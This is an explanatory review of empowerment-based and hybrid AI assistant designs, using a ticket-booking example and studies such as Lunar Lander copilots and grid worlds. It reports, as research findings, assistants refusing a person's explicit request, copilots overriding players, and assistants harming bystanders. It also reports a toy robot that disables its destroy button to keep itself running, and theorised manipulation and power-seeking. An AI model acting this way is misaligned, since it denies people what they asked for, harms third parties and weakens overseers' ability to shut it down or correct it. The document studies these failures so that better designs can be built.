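# Hybrid and constrained designs for AI assistants that empower people

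## What empowerment-based assistance is and where it fails

Empowerment-based assistance is an approach to building AI assistants, including robots, that try to increase a person's control over what happens next without working out which outcome the person wants. If someone is stuck in a hallway full of heavy boxes, the assistant moves boxes until the person can walk wherever they like. A more typical assistant guesses which door the person is heading for and clears the way to it.

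Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed this measure of control, which they named empowerment, in 2005 as a drive for artificial agents with no particular task. An agent with this drive prefers situations in which its own actions make a large difference, measured in bits. Later researchers applied the same idea to increasing someone else's control. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to raise a human partner's empowerment and tested them with real users, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

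Empowerment fails in several ways as an assistant's only objective, and its proponents point out some of them. Hybrid designs try to fix these failures by combining empowerment with a reward or an inferred goal. Constrained designs limit what counts as empowerment or what the assistant may do to increase it, or they use empowerment only as a limit on how the assistant pursues another goal. The definitions come first because several of the failures follow directly from how empowerment is calculated.

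### Empowerment and effective empowerment

For a person in state $s$, looking $T$ steps ahead, Du and colleagues give the standard definition:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_1 \ldots A_T \mid s)} I(A_1 \ldots A_T \,;\, S_T \mid s)$$

The empowerment of a state is the most information that the person's next $T$ actions can carry about the resulting state of the world, across all ways of choosing those actions. The $I$ stands for mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once you know the actions. The definition treats the world as a noisy channel with actions as input and later states as output, so this maximum is called the channel capacity. It is 0 bits if nothing the person does makes any difference, and $\log_2 n$ bits if they can reliably choose among $n$ outcomes.

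Only distinguishable outcomes count toward empowerment. In a toy example from the same paper, a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two of the others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

Suppose an assistant holds refundable tickets to eight cities, all for the same morning, and the person can use any one of them. These eight possible outcomes give the person 3 bits of empowerment. The person asks for a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon instead, perhaps because it is cheaper. This means giving up the other seven cities, which leaves one outcome and $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. An assistant that maximizes only empowerment would therefore refuse. Explaining or repeating the request would not change the result, because no term in the formula represents what the person wants.

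The maximum in the formula is hard to compute outside small worlds, and it credits people with ways of acting that they may never use. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore work with what they call effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the information under the way the person actually behaves. The version that Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* is the easiest to compare with the first formula. In the same symbols:

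$$E(s) = I(A_1 \ldots A_T \,;\, S_T \mid s), \quad \text{with actions drawn from the person's real behavior}$$

This quantity measures how much knowing the actions a person actually takes helps you predict where things end up. Myers and colleagues apply this idea at each step, taking the information between the person's current action and the state at a random later moment. They then add up these amounts over the whole interaction, giving later steps less weight.

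With this change, a traveler who is equally likely to pick any of the eight cities still has 3 bits of effective empowerment. A traveler who would always pick Lisbon has 0 bits, even with all eight tickets available, because their choice is already known. An assistant that has learned this about the traveler can buy the non-refundable ticket without lowering the score, but buying it doesn't raise the score either. An assistant trained on many travelers with different tastes still calculates 3 bits and still refuses to buy the ticket. The score also now depends on the person's habits, which an assistant may be able to influence.

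### Guessing what the person wants

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates what a person wants from what they do or say, then acts on that estimate. A typical system assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates the probabilities as the person acts. If a traveler starts reading about Lisbon's trams, the system raises the probability that they want to go to Lisbon and lowers the probability for Oslo. Each update needs a model of how someone with a given goal would behave. The usual model is that people mostly do what serves their goal, with some random error. A more ambitious variant, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to recover from the person's behavior a whole reward function, which gives a score to every situation.

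The assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a formal model that includes the same uncertainty. The person and the assistant share one reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The assistant scores well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to watch, ask and hold off while it is unsure. The person has a reason to act in ways that show what they want. Given the Lisbon request, the assistant buys the ticket once it is confident enough that the person means it.

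Du and colleagues describe two ways an assistant can fail when it infers a person's goal. Its model of human behavior can be wrong, because people's mistakes don't follow the simple random pattern it assumes, or the true goal can be missing from the list of goals it considers. Either way, the assistant can settle on a goal the person does not have, and its help then makes things worse. When the list was short and correct, though, goal inference did better than empowerment in their experiments. Myers and colleagues add that people may not know their own goals or may change them, and that optimizing even a slightly wrong reward can do serious harm. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games in particular require a true utility function to exist and behavior to be enough to identify it.

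Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest case for skipping inference of what people want. Cannell argues that money, health, knowledge and influence are useful for nearly any final aim, so a safe AI can simply give people more of these and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Myers and colleagues prove a related result. They assume that the person tends to choose better actions over worse ones, that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that every state is reachable. Then, over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the person earns. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on average reward. But this result depends heavily on the even spread, and the average is taken over everything a person might conceivably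 want, so it guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal.

### Measuring power by goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham keep the refusal to guess but change what the assistant measures. Channel capacity, they argue, has no clear connection to getting what one wants, which is most of what people mean by power. Their measure starts from a broad set of goals a person could have. Each goal $g$ is a set of states in which it counts as attained. The goal-attainment capability $C$ of a person in state $s$ is then:

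$$C_g(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } s \text{ is in } g; \qquad C_g(s) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\,C_g(s')\,] \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1, and $C$ is 0 if everything has ended with the goal unmet. Worked through step by step, this gives the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it. Individual power adds up the capabilities over all the goals:

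$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $I$ denotes power, not mutual information. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which gives reliable options more weight than unreliable ones. With eight refundable tickets and eight goals of the form "be in this city", every capability is 1 if we ignore the delay, and power is 3 bits, as before. If each flight has a one-in-ten chance of cancellation, every capability falls to 0.9. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum of the squared capabilities is 8 × 0.81 = 6.48, and power is about 2.7 bits.

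The assistant has no belief about which goal the person actually has, but it needs a model of how they would act if they had each goal. That model can include human error, so a traveler who cannot use the booking site has less power on this measure. Channel capacity does not reflect this difficulty because it assumes the person makes the best possible choices.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a person with enough power over goals must also have a certain amount of empowerment, but that empowerment can be large while every goal is out of reach. In the paper's simulations of random one-step worlds, the two scores were somewhat correlated, but the same state ranked best on both only about half the time.

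Counting goals does not solve the ticket problem, because only one goal remains within reach after the purchase and power is again 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would delay carrying out an irreversible order and ask for confirmation, but would eventually obey, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain the goals behind them. They support this with a toy model rather than tests on people.

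### The failures and the designs that answer them

Five failures account for most of the repairs that researchers have proposed.

- The assistant opposes commitment, as with the ticket to Lisbon; Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and so has fewer places to go on vacation. Four designs address this: adding a task reward, falling back on empowerment only while the goal is uncertain, using an empowerment floor (a minimum that the assistant must respect while it pursues something else), and letting an explicit request take priority.
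- The assistant creates worthless options. A choice of 1,024 luggage-tag designs is worth 10 bits against 3 for the cities, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such a gap can be as large as you like; the answer is to restrict which outcomes and choices count.
- The assistant changes the person instead of the world, for example by talking a traveler out of caring where they go. A path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects only along permitted causal routes, is meant to remove the incentive.
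- The assistant harms bystanders, people affected by an assistant that serves someone else, for example by holding seats that other travelers need. An empowerment floor can protect them too, once the designer has chosen a baseline, meaning the state or course of events with which to compare their present empowerment.
- The assistant ends up with power over the person, who has 3 bits only as long as the assistant agrees to hand over a ticket. Designs built on non-domination, the idea that freedom means nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, count guaranteed options: the outcomes a person can secure whatever the assistant chooses to do.

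An assistant that empowers its user can disempower bystanders. Yang and colleagues generated 400 grid worlds of 5 by 5 squares, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment. In 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly. In one case the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the run. When the assistant instead inferred the user's goal, the rates were 49 to 96 percent, and they were highest when it could also freeze the bystander in place. I don't expect these percentages to hold outside a toy world, but the mechanism does not depend on the grid, because neither objective has a term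 for the bystander.

The evidence that these assistants might manipulate people or gain power over them is theoretical so far, and some of it comes from the approach's proponents. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. In their model of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button under most settings, because its destruction would permanently end its help.

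In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes makes the more basic objection that people want fun, beauty, friendship and many other things for their own sake, and want empowerment largely as a means to them. An AI that maximizes human empowerment has no reason to let people trade their power for those things, and it has some reason to stop them wanting to. Byrnes imagines smart contracts that manage cooperation better than trust does. People without any feelings of trust or friendship might then be more empowered, but Byrnes would still call that a bad outcome.

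Byrnes's post includes two replies from Cannell. The first is to have the AI maximize human empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, so that how people use that power in 2049 doesn't affect its objective. Byrnes grants that this removes the specific problem. In the ticket example, an assistant that maximizes the traveler's options as of Monday noon has no reason to block a purchase on Monday afternoon, though it would still refuse one on Sunday. The second reply is to learn people's short-term wants directly and use empowerment only for the long term, a hybrid design that explains the "almost" in the original essay's title. Byrnes considers this a step in the right direction, but suspects that once the other component is good enough, the empowerment part will be unnecessary or even counterproductive, because an AI that aimed at human flourishing would empower people anyway wherever that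 helped.

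## Adding empowerment to a task reward

The simplest hybrid design adds the two objectives together. When Du and colleagues proposed it in 2020, they gave the assistant an ordinary reward plus a bonus for the person's empowerment:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ is the state of the assistant and $s_h$ the state of the person. The original reward covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much reward each unit of estimated empowerment adds. The assistant learns by trial and error to maximize the combined reward over time.

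In the main experiment by Du and colleagues, the original reward depended on the person's goal, which was to land a spacecraft in the right place. The assistant could not see that place, but it could see the person's recent actions and might infer the place from them. A peer reviewer pointed out that this setup already combined goal-directed help with help that ignores goals. That makes the experiment a useful test of the hybrid.

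### Using variance in place of empowerment

Computing empowerment takes too long for an assistant that has to learn while a person is playing. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with a rough measure of how widely the possible futures spread out:

1. Start from the current state.
2. Simulate a sequence of random actions and record the state it ends in.
3. Return to the starting state and repeat, for a set number of sequences.
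4. Take the variance of the recorded final states and use it as the bonus.

In the spacecraft experiment they simulated ten sequences from each state and took the variance of the craft's final positions.

They checked this proxy in two settings where they could compare it with real empowerment. For a swinging pendulum, both measures were highest when the pendulum stood upright. In a grid world where an assistant moves blocks out of a trapped person's way, the person reached the goal in 99 or 100 percent of trials with the proxy, depending on the layout, and in every trial with real empowerment. With the proxy, however, a person trapped in a corner needed 8.8 steps on average instead of 5.2, and the assistant occasionally put a block on the goal.

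Variance differs from empowerment in ways that matter outside these settings. It measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. Two equally likely positions 10 meters apart have a variance of 25 and give 1 bit of empowerment, while eight equally likely positions in a row, 1 meter apart, have a variance of 5.25 and give 3 bits. Variance also depends on the unit of measurement, so switching from meters to centimeters changes how much weight the same coefficient gives it.

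Another problem with the proxy is that, unlike empowerment, it counts variation that has nothing to do with the person's actions. Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes noise is low and about the same everywhere. A reviewer gave the example of a smart wheelchair choosing between a pedestrian crossing and jaywalking. The crossing almost always leads to the other side of the street, while jaywalking can end in many different ways, so the proxy could score jaywalking higher.

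### The Lunar Lander study

Lunar Lander is a simple video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Du and colleagues trained a copilot, an assistant that receives the player's input and decides which action the craft takes. The copilot also received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. The setup and the simulated players came from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The copilot in that paper overrides the player only when the player's action looks worse than the best one by more than a set margin.

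The baseline was the same copilot without the empowerment bonus. The simulated players were degraded versions of a trained pilot that landed 58.2 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of successful landings for each player with its best copilot, averaged over ten training runs.

| Simulated player | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
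| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways toward the flags but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped three of the four players and made little difference to the slow one. For the player that made random mistakes, the copilot without the bonus was worse than no copilot. Du and colleagues tried coefficients for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and kept 0.001 because it worked best. The tuning gave the hybrid some advantage, since the plain copilot had no coefficient to adjust.

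Twenty people then played the game. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first. Both copilots had already trained with the slow simulated player, and they kept learning during play. People landed successfully in 17 percent of rounds with the plain copilot and in 33 percent with the empowerment bonus, again at a coefficient of 0.001. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

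The participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control over the craft higher (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Several said the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. So there is good evidence that the bonus made people more successful, but only weak evidence that it made them feel more in control.

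Du and colleagues report landing rates but not crash rates, so a failed round could be a crash, a flight off the screen or a craft still in the air when time ran out. The distinction matters because they found that a copilot with too high an empowerment coefficient overrides the player and hovers. They acknowledge that a copilot that mostly pursues empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

Hovering is the same failure as refusing to buy the ticket to Lisbon. A steady craft in the air can still reach many positions, while a landed craft stays where it is, so the bonus falls to almost nothing when the player succeeds. The proxy also depends only on the state of the craft. A copilot that ignores the player's inputs can still earn the full bonus, because the simulated actions show what the craft could do, whether or not the player could make it do so.

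### Why a coefficient that works in one case fails in another

The ticket example shows how narrow the range of workable coefficients can be. Suppose that fulfilling the traveler's request is worth 1 and each bit of empowerment is worth $c$. Buying the non-refundable ticket earns 1 and leaves the traveler with 0 bits. Keeping refundable tickets to $n$ cities earns $c \log_2 n$. The assistant therefore buys the ticket only if

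$$c < \frac{1}{\log_2 n}$$

With eight cities, the limit on the coefficient is 1/3. A coefficient of 0.2 works, because 3 bits are then worth 0.6, less than 1. If the assistant holds tickets to 1,024 cities, the same coefficient makes 10 bits worth 2, and the assistant refuses the same request from the same traveler. The two choices are worth the same at 32 cities, and with more cities than that the assistant refuses.

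A smaller coefficient solves this but weakens the protection elsewhere. At 0.05, 10 bits are worth only 0.5, so the assistant buys the ticket. But the choice among the original eight cities is then worth 0.15, and the assistant would give up all of the traveler's choices for any task reward larger than that.

The length of the task also matters, because Du and colleagues' formula adds the bonus at every step, while completing a task may be rewarded only once. Suppose the Lisbon fare is on sale only today, and the assistant could otherwise keep the eight tickets for ten days. With a coefficient of 0.2 and a daily bonus, keeping them adds 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6 to its reward if we ignore discounting, so the assistant now refuses even with eight cities. A round of Lunar Lander can last 1,000 steps, so a hovering copilot can collect the bonus many times.

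Other kinds of bonus raise the same difficulty. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), simulated robot arms earned a reward for completing a task, as judged by a model that interprets images, plus a bonus for exploring. The researchers tried weights of 1, 10 and 50 on the success reward. At 1, the exploration bonus could dominate and the robot learned poorly. At 50, it did well at opening a faucet but became unstable and much worse at sliding a plate. They used 10 for all their experiments. The robots were not assisting anyone, but the study shows that researchers in late 2026 still set such weights by trial and error, and that a weight that works for one task can fail on another.

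### What a fixed weight assumes about the reward

A fixed coefficient also assumes a fixed level of trust in the task reward. Keeping options open is valuable when the reward may be wrong, because the person can still correct the mistake, but there is little reason to do so when the designer is certain that the reward matches what the person wants. For example, with eight cities and a coefficient of 0.2, the assistant buys the ticket to Lisbon whether the traveler typed the request and checked it twice or a speech recognizer picked it up in a noisy station.

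One possible reply is to normalize empowerment by dividing it by the most the person could have. Having all eight of eight possible cities available then scores 1, and so does having all 1,024 of 1,024. Any coefficient below 1 allows the purchase in both cases, at least when the bonus is given once. But the designer has to decide what the maximum is. If the assistant recalculates it as it acts, destroying options can raise the score. Four available cities out of eight score 2/3 (2 bits out of 3), but if the other four become permanently unreachable, the same four score 1. Normalizing also doesn't help when the assistant mishears a request.

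Another reply is to start the coefficient high and lower it over time. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and drops by 0.05 a day. With eight cities and a single bonus, the assistant refuses to buy the ticket for the first four days and agrees on the fifth, when the coefficient reaches 0.3. This protects a traveler who is still deciding, but one who was sure from the start has to wait for no reason. The coefficient could instead depend on how confident the assistant is about the goal, but then the assistant would have to infer goals after all.

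The designer can also tune the coefficient separately for each task, as Du and colleagues did for Lunar Lander. This works when there is a clear measure of success, such as the landing rate. A general-purpose assistant has no equally obvious measure. A designer who could measure how well each purchase served the traveler could reward the assistant for that directly and might not need the empowerment bonus.

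The choice of measure also affects which weight looks best. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects and felt less in control when the robot acted more autonomously toward the goal. A weight chosen only for task success could therefore reduce people's control, which the bonus is supposed to protect.

### Learning the weight or removing it

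Researchers studying shared control, in which a person and an assistant operate the same machine, later looked for ways to avoid setting a weight by hand. Most of this work concerns how much the assistant intervenes rather than how much empowerment the person has, but the two problems are similar.

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, penalize the copilot each time it replaces the person's action. They found that the right penalty varies greatly with the environment and the scale of the rewards, so they let the system adjust it. The user chooses an acceptable intervention rate, say 10 percent. Each intervention raises the penalty by 0.9 of a small unit, and each step without one lowers it by 0.1 of that unit. These changes cancel out when the copilot intervenes in one step out of ten. A person can understand "I want to lose control at most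 10 percent of the time" much more easily than a penalty of 2 or 5. The same method could adjust the weight on empowerment until the person keeps a chosen amount of it, which would in effect set an empowerment floor.

In tests with simulated players, the self-adjusting penalty raised scores, but the copilot tended to intervene often even when the target was 0, 10 or 20 percent. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method does not suit people who want very little help. A fixed penalty reached the best scores with the fewest interventions, but choosing it required a good understanding of the reward.

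A weight can also change from moment to moment. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a drone-racing coach that mixes the learner's commands with an expert's. The coach learns how much expert control to add, giving more help to beginners and changing the amount sharply near the gates, where crashes are likely. They randomly assigned 33 people to this coach or one of two others. People trained with the adaptive coach cut their lap times by 27.9 percent on average and had 3.52 fewer failures per lap, while neither of the other groups showed a reliable change in lap time. This is good evidence that a learned weight can leave people more capable. But the coach learned the weight from a reward for improving skill at a known task, so the method again depends on having something clear to measure.

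McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) remove the weight entirely in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*. Their copilot compares its action with the player's under every possible goal and steps in only if its action is better for all of them. They tested it with eight people on a version of Lunar Lander and, unlike Du and colleagues, counted each kind of failure separately. The standard copilot in this table always adjusts the player's input by a fixed amount and has no empowerment bonus.

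| Outcome, % of rounds | Player alone | Standard copilot | Copilot that steps in selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the goal | 14.0 | 68.2 | 91.7 |
| Crashed or flew off the screen | 85.8 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Ran out of time | 0.0 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2 | 14.4 | 0.0 |

The standard copilot crashed least but kept people from landing in about one in seven rounds, so empowerment bonuses are not the only cause of that failure. In simulation, selective intervention also beat Tan and colleagues' penalty when both used the same type of neural network. For the player that made random mistakes, 83 percent of landings succeeded with selective intervention, compared with 58 percent with the penalty. For the slow player, the rates were 96 and 76 percent.

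The method needs an expert, trained in a simulator, that can score actions for each goal. It also needs a set of possible goals, although McMahan and colleagues found that made-up goals worked well enough in a robot-arm task. In the ticket example, the rule would let the traveler buy the ticket to Lisbon whether there were eight cities or 1,024, because buying it is the right action for at least one possible goal. For the same reason, the rule would not protect a traveler who clicked on Lisbon by mistake.

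## Falling back on empowerment when the goal is uncertain

A hybrid with a fixed coefficient on empowerment gives keeping a traveler's options open the same weight after they have confirmed Lisbon three times as before they said anything. A more flexible hybrid infers the person's goal and relies on empowerment only while the inference is uncertain. Du and colleagues suggested combining the two methods after an experiment in which empowerment always worked but was slower than goal inference, which often failed.

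### The block-moving experiment

The experiment used the same grid world where Du and colleagues checked their variance proxy. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move a block to any free cell next to it. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. The person started either in a corner, hemmed in by two blocks, or in the center, with a block on each of the four sides.

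The goal-inferring assistant updated its probabilities after every step the person took. In one version it considered only two candidate cells, which might or might not include the true goal. In another it considered every cell. The empowerment assistant did not use candidate goals. It simulated 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks.

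Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The table shows the success rates and, in parentheses, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in corner | Person starts in center |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
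| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Empowerment never failed, but in the center it needed nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list. Leaving failed trials out of the step counts makes goal inference look better than it was. For example, its average of 2.27 steps in the center covers only the half of the trials that succeeded. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the average would be about 501.

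The failures came from a deadlock. An assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal would put a block on top of it. The person, unable to move the block, would walk up to it and wait. Waiting gave the assistant no new evidence about where the goal was, so its probabilities didn't change and it left the block there until time ran out.

Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would end the deadlock. A block next to the person limits where they can go, so an assistant acting to increase their empowerment would move it away, which would also uncover the goal. The researchers did not build this hybrid, and the result would depend on what makes the assistant switch.

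### Switching at a confidence threshold

The simplest rule is to pursue the most likely goal if its probability is above some threshold, say 0.8, and to maximize empowerment otherwise. In the ticket example, the assistant would keep all eight refundable tickets while the probability of Lisbon is 0.79 and buy the non-refundable one at 0.81. This rule is easy to explain and check, but under it the assistant needs to be as confident to open the airline's website as to make a purchase that nobody can undo.

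A threshold would end the deadlock only if the assistant was unsure when the person started waiting. If it had given the wrong cell a probability of 0.9, that probability would not change and the assistant would never switch to empowerment. It would need a second trigger, such as a lack of progress. That would work in the grid world, where a person stands still only when blocked, but someone standing still in a kitchen may just be thinking.

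In robotics, systems with a confidence threshold usually fall back on giving no help, as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. They tested one such system in a study where people used a joystick to steer a robot arm and spear one of three bites of food. The system's confidence was below the threshold 69 percent of the time, and first reached it after 29.4 seconds on average. The hardest part, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning, so people had to do most of it themselves. Help that doesn't depend on the goal would have been useful during that time.

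A threshold can also make an assistant commit too firmly. In another study by the same team, a robot stamped gift boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The threshold version predicted which box the person would work on next, chose a different one to stamp once it was 50 percent confident, and then stopped watching for changes until it had finished stamping.

### Letting the weight follow the belief

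A gradual version replaces the threshold with a weight that changes with the assistant's confidence. If $p$ is the probability of the most likely goal, one simple form is:

$$\text{score} = p \cdot R_{\text{goal}} + (1-p) \cdot c \cdot \mathcal{E}$$

Here $R_{\text{goal}}$ is the reward for achieving that goal, $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's empowerment and $c$ is again a coefficient. Suppose the ticket to Lisbon is worth 1 and $c$ is 0.2. Buying the ticket scores $p$ and keeping eight cities open scores 0.6 × (1 − $p$), so the assistant buys once $p$ is above 0.375. With 1,024 cities, it buys once $p$ is above about 0.67, but an assistant with a fixed coefficient of 0.2 would never buy.

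The assistant now agrees eventually, but the coefficient still matters. At 0.375, the traveler probably wants to go somewhere other than Lisbon, so buying a non-refundable ticket is premature. A larger coefficient would raise the limit for eight cities, but also for 1,024.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) studied a similar weight in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*. Their system, BRACE, mixes a person's commands with an expert controller's and learns how large the expert's share should be. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best share falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles make the task harder. In a study where 12 people steered a cursor around obstacles, the expert's share started at about 0.28 on average and rose to about 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People reached the target in 98.3 percent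 of trials with BRACE and 72.1 percent without help.

These results support giving more help when the assistant is more confident about the person's goal. They don't show that it should fall back on empowerment when it is unsure, because BRACE gives control back to the person instead. The proof also assumes that more help benefits the true goal more than it benefits the average candidate goal. If the same help is equally useful for every candidate, uncertainty is no reason to withhold it.

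### Weighting each goal by its probability

Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to combine the two aims in a single formula. They would replace the equal sum over goals in their measure of power with an average weighted by the assistant's belief about what the person wants. If $b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, power becomes:

$$I_b(s) = \log_2 \sum_g b(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

An assistant that never updates its belief gives all goals equal weight and ranks situations as the original measure does. An assistant that learns quickly soon puts nearly all the weight on one goal and acts as an ordinary helper. Heitzig and Potham describe the learning rate as a way to choose a point between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant. They also mention an unlearning rate, which would matter for people who change their minds.

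To see how this works, suppose the eight refundable tickets are standby tickets, each of which gets the traveler onto the flight 80 percent of the time. The non-refundable ticket to Lisbon guarantees a seat but gives up the other cities. Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice for the exponent $\zeta$. The logarithm doesn't affect which option scores higher, so it is enough to compare the sums:

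- Keeping all eight cities open gives each one a capability of 0.8. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is 0.8² = 0.64.
- Booking Lisbon gives a capability of 1 for Lisbon and 0 for everywhere else. The sum is $p$, the probability that the traveler wants Lisbon.

The assistant therefore books when $p$ is above 0.64. The threshold would be the same with 1,024 cities, because adding cities that the traveler probably doesn't want no longer adds to the score. If the assistant had no belief about the destination and weighted all cities equally, the eight standby tickets would score 8 × 0.64 = 5.12 against 1 for Lisbon, and it would never book.

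The limit depends instead on how much more reliable the commitment is. If the refundable tickets always work, keeping them scores 1 and the assistant doesn't book unless it is completely certain. This brings back the original problem, in which the traveler wanted the non-refundable ticket because it was cheaper. The formula doesn't account for the price unless the designer adds goals such as "be in Lisbon with 200 euros left".

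The exponent can also make the assistant commit too early. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the traveler wants to go to Lisbon. Booking Lisbon then gives them a 70 percent chance of getting where they want to go, while the standby tickets give them 80 percent. The assistant books Lisbon anyway, because 0.7 is more than 0.8 squared, or 0.64. With an exponent of 1, it would wait until the probability of Lisbon passed 0.8, which gives the traveler the best chance.

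Favoring reliable options this way makes sense when measuring how much control a person has. But when the weights are probabilities, the same exponent rewards the assistant for gambling on one goal. Heitzig and Potham's derivation of the formula also assumes that all goals count equally, so it does not apply to the weighted version. They present the weighted version as future work and do not test it.

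### Planning for several goals at once

With an exponent of 1, the weighted sum is the discounted probability that the person gets what they want, given what the assistant believes. An assistant that maximizes this sum doesn't value empowerment separately, but it still keeps the eight tickets until it is fairly sure about Lisbon. Goal inference can therefore preserve options by itself, as long as the assistant plans for all the goals it considers possible, not only the most likely one.

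Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) built a robot assistant on this principle in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. Shared autonomy is another name for shared control. The assistant repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Update the probability of each goal from the person's latest joystick input.
2. For each goal, estimate how much effort or time would remain after each possible robot action if that goal were the right one.
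3. Average these costs across the goals, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Take the action with the lowest average cost.

In symbols, the cost of robot action $a$ in state $x$, given the person's input $u$, is:

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,a,u)$$

When the robot's hand is directly between two objects the person is equally likely to want, moving toward one means moving away from the other, so the assistant does nothing until the person shows a preference. When both objects are ahead of the hand, the assistant moves it forward even without knowing which one the person wants, because that helps with either.

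The first step uses only the person's inputs and ignores where the hand has moved. Otherwise the robot could drift toward one object, treat the drift as evidence that the person wanted it, and become more confident in its own guess.

The method is called hindsight optimization because step 2 treats the goal as if it will become known at the next moment. An exact solution would also plan for what the assistant might learn later, but that is usually too hard to compute. Because the assistant expects to know the goal so soon, it slightly overvalues keeping options open and never acts just to gain information. For example, it would not ask the traveler which city they prefer. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot arm because the person constantly gives input anyway.

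In the feeding study, this assistant turned the fork and moved it toward all three bites before it knew which one the person wanted. People succeeded more often and finished faster than with the threshold system, and they ranked the assistant higher, but they felt less in control. Javdani and colleagues found the same loss of control in an earlier grasping study with ten people. Those participants tended to prefer the threshold system even though it was slower, but the preference was not statistically significant. So planning over several goals can keep a person's options open without making them feel in control.

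### What an explicit bonus adds

If planning over goals already preserves useful options, an empowerment bonus is probably unnecessary when the true goal is on the list and the probabilities are reasonable. In that case, the bonus mostly rewards options the person is unlikely to want, and it can pull the robot's hand back to a position from which it can reach everything.

The case for an empowerment bonus is stronger when the true goal isn't among those the assistant considers. Suppose the assistant thinks the traveler wants to visit either Lisbon or Oslo, but the traveler actually wants to visit Athens. A planner that considers only Lisbon and Oslo would give up a ticket to Athens for any small benefit, because the ticket doesn't help with either goal. An assistant that also values empowerment across all eight cities has a reason to keep the ticket.

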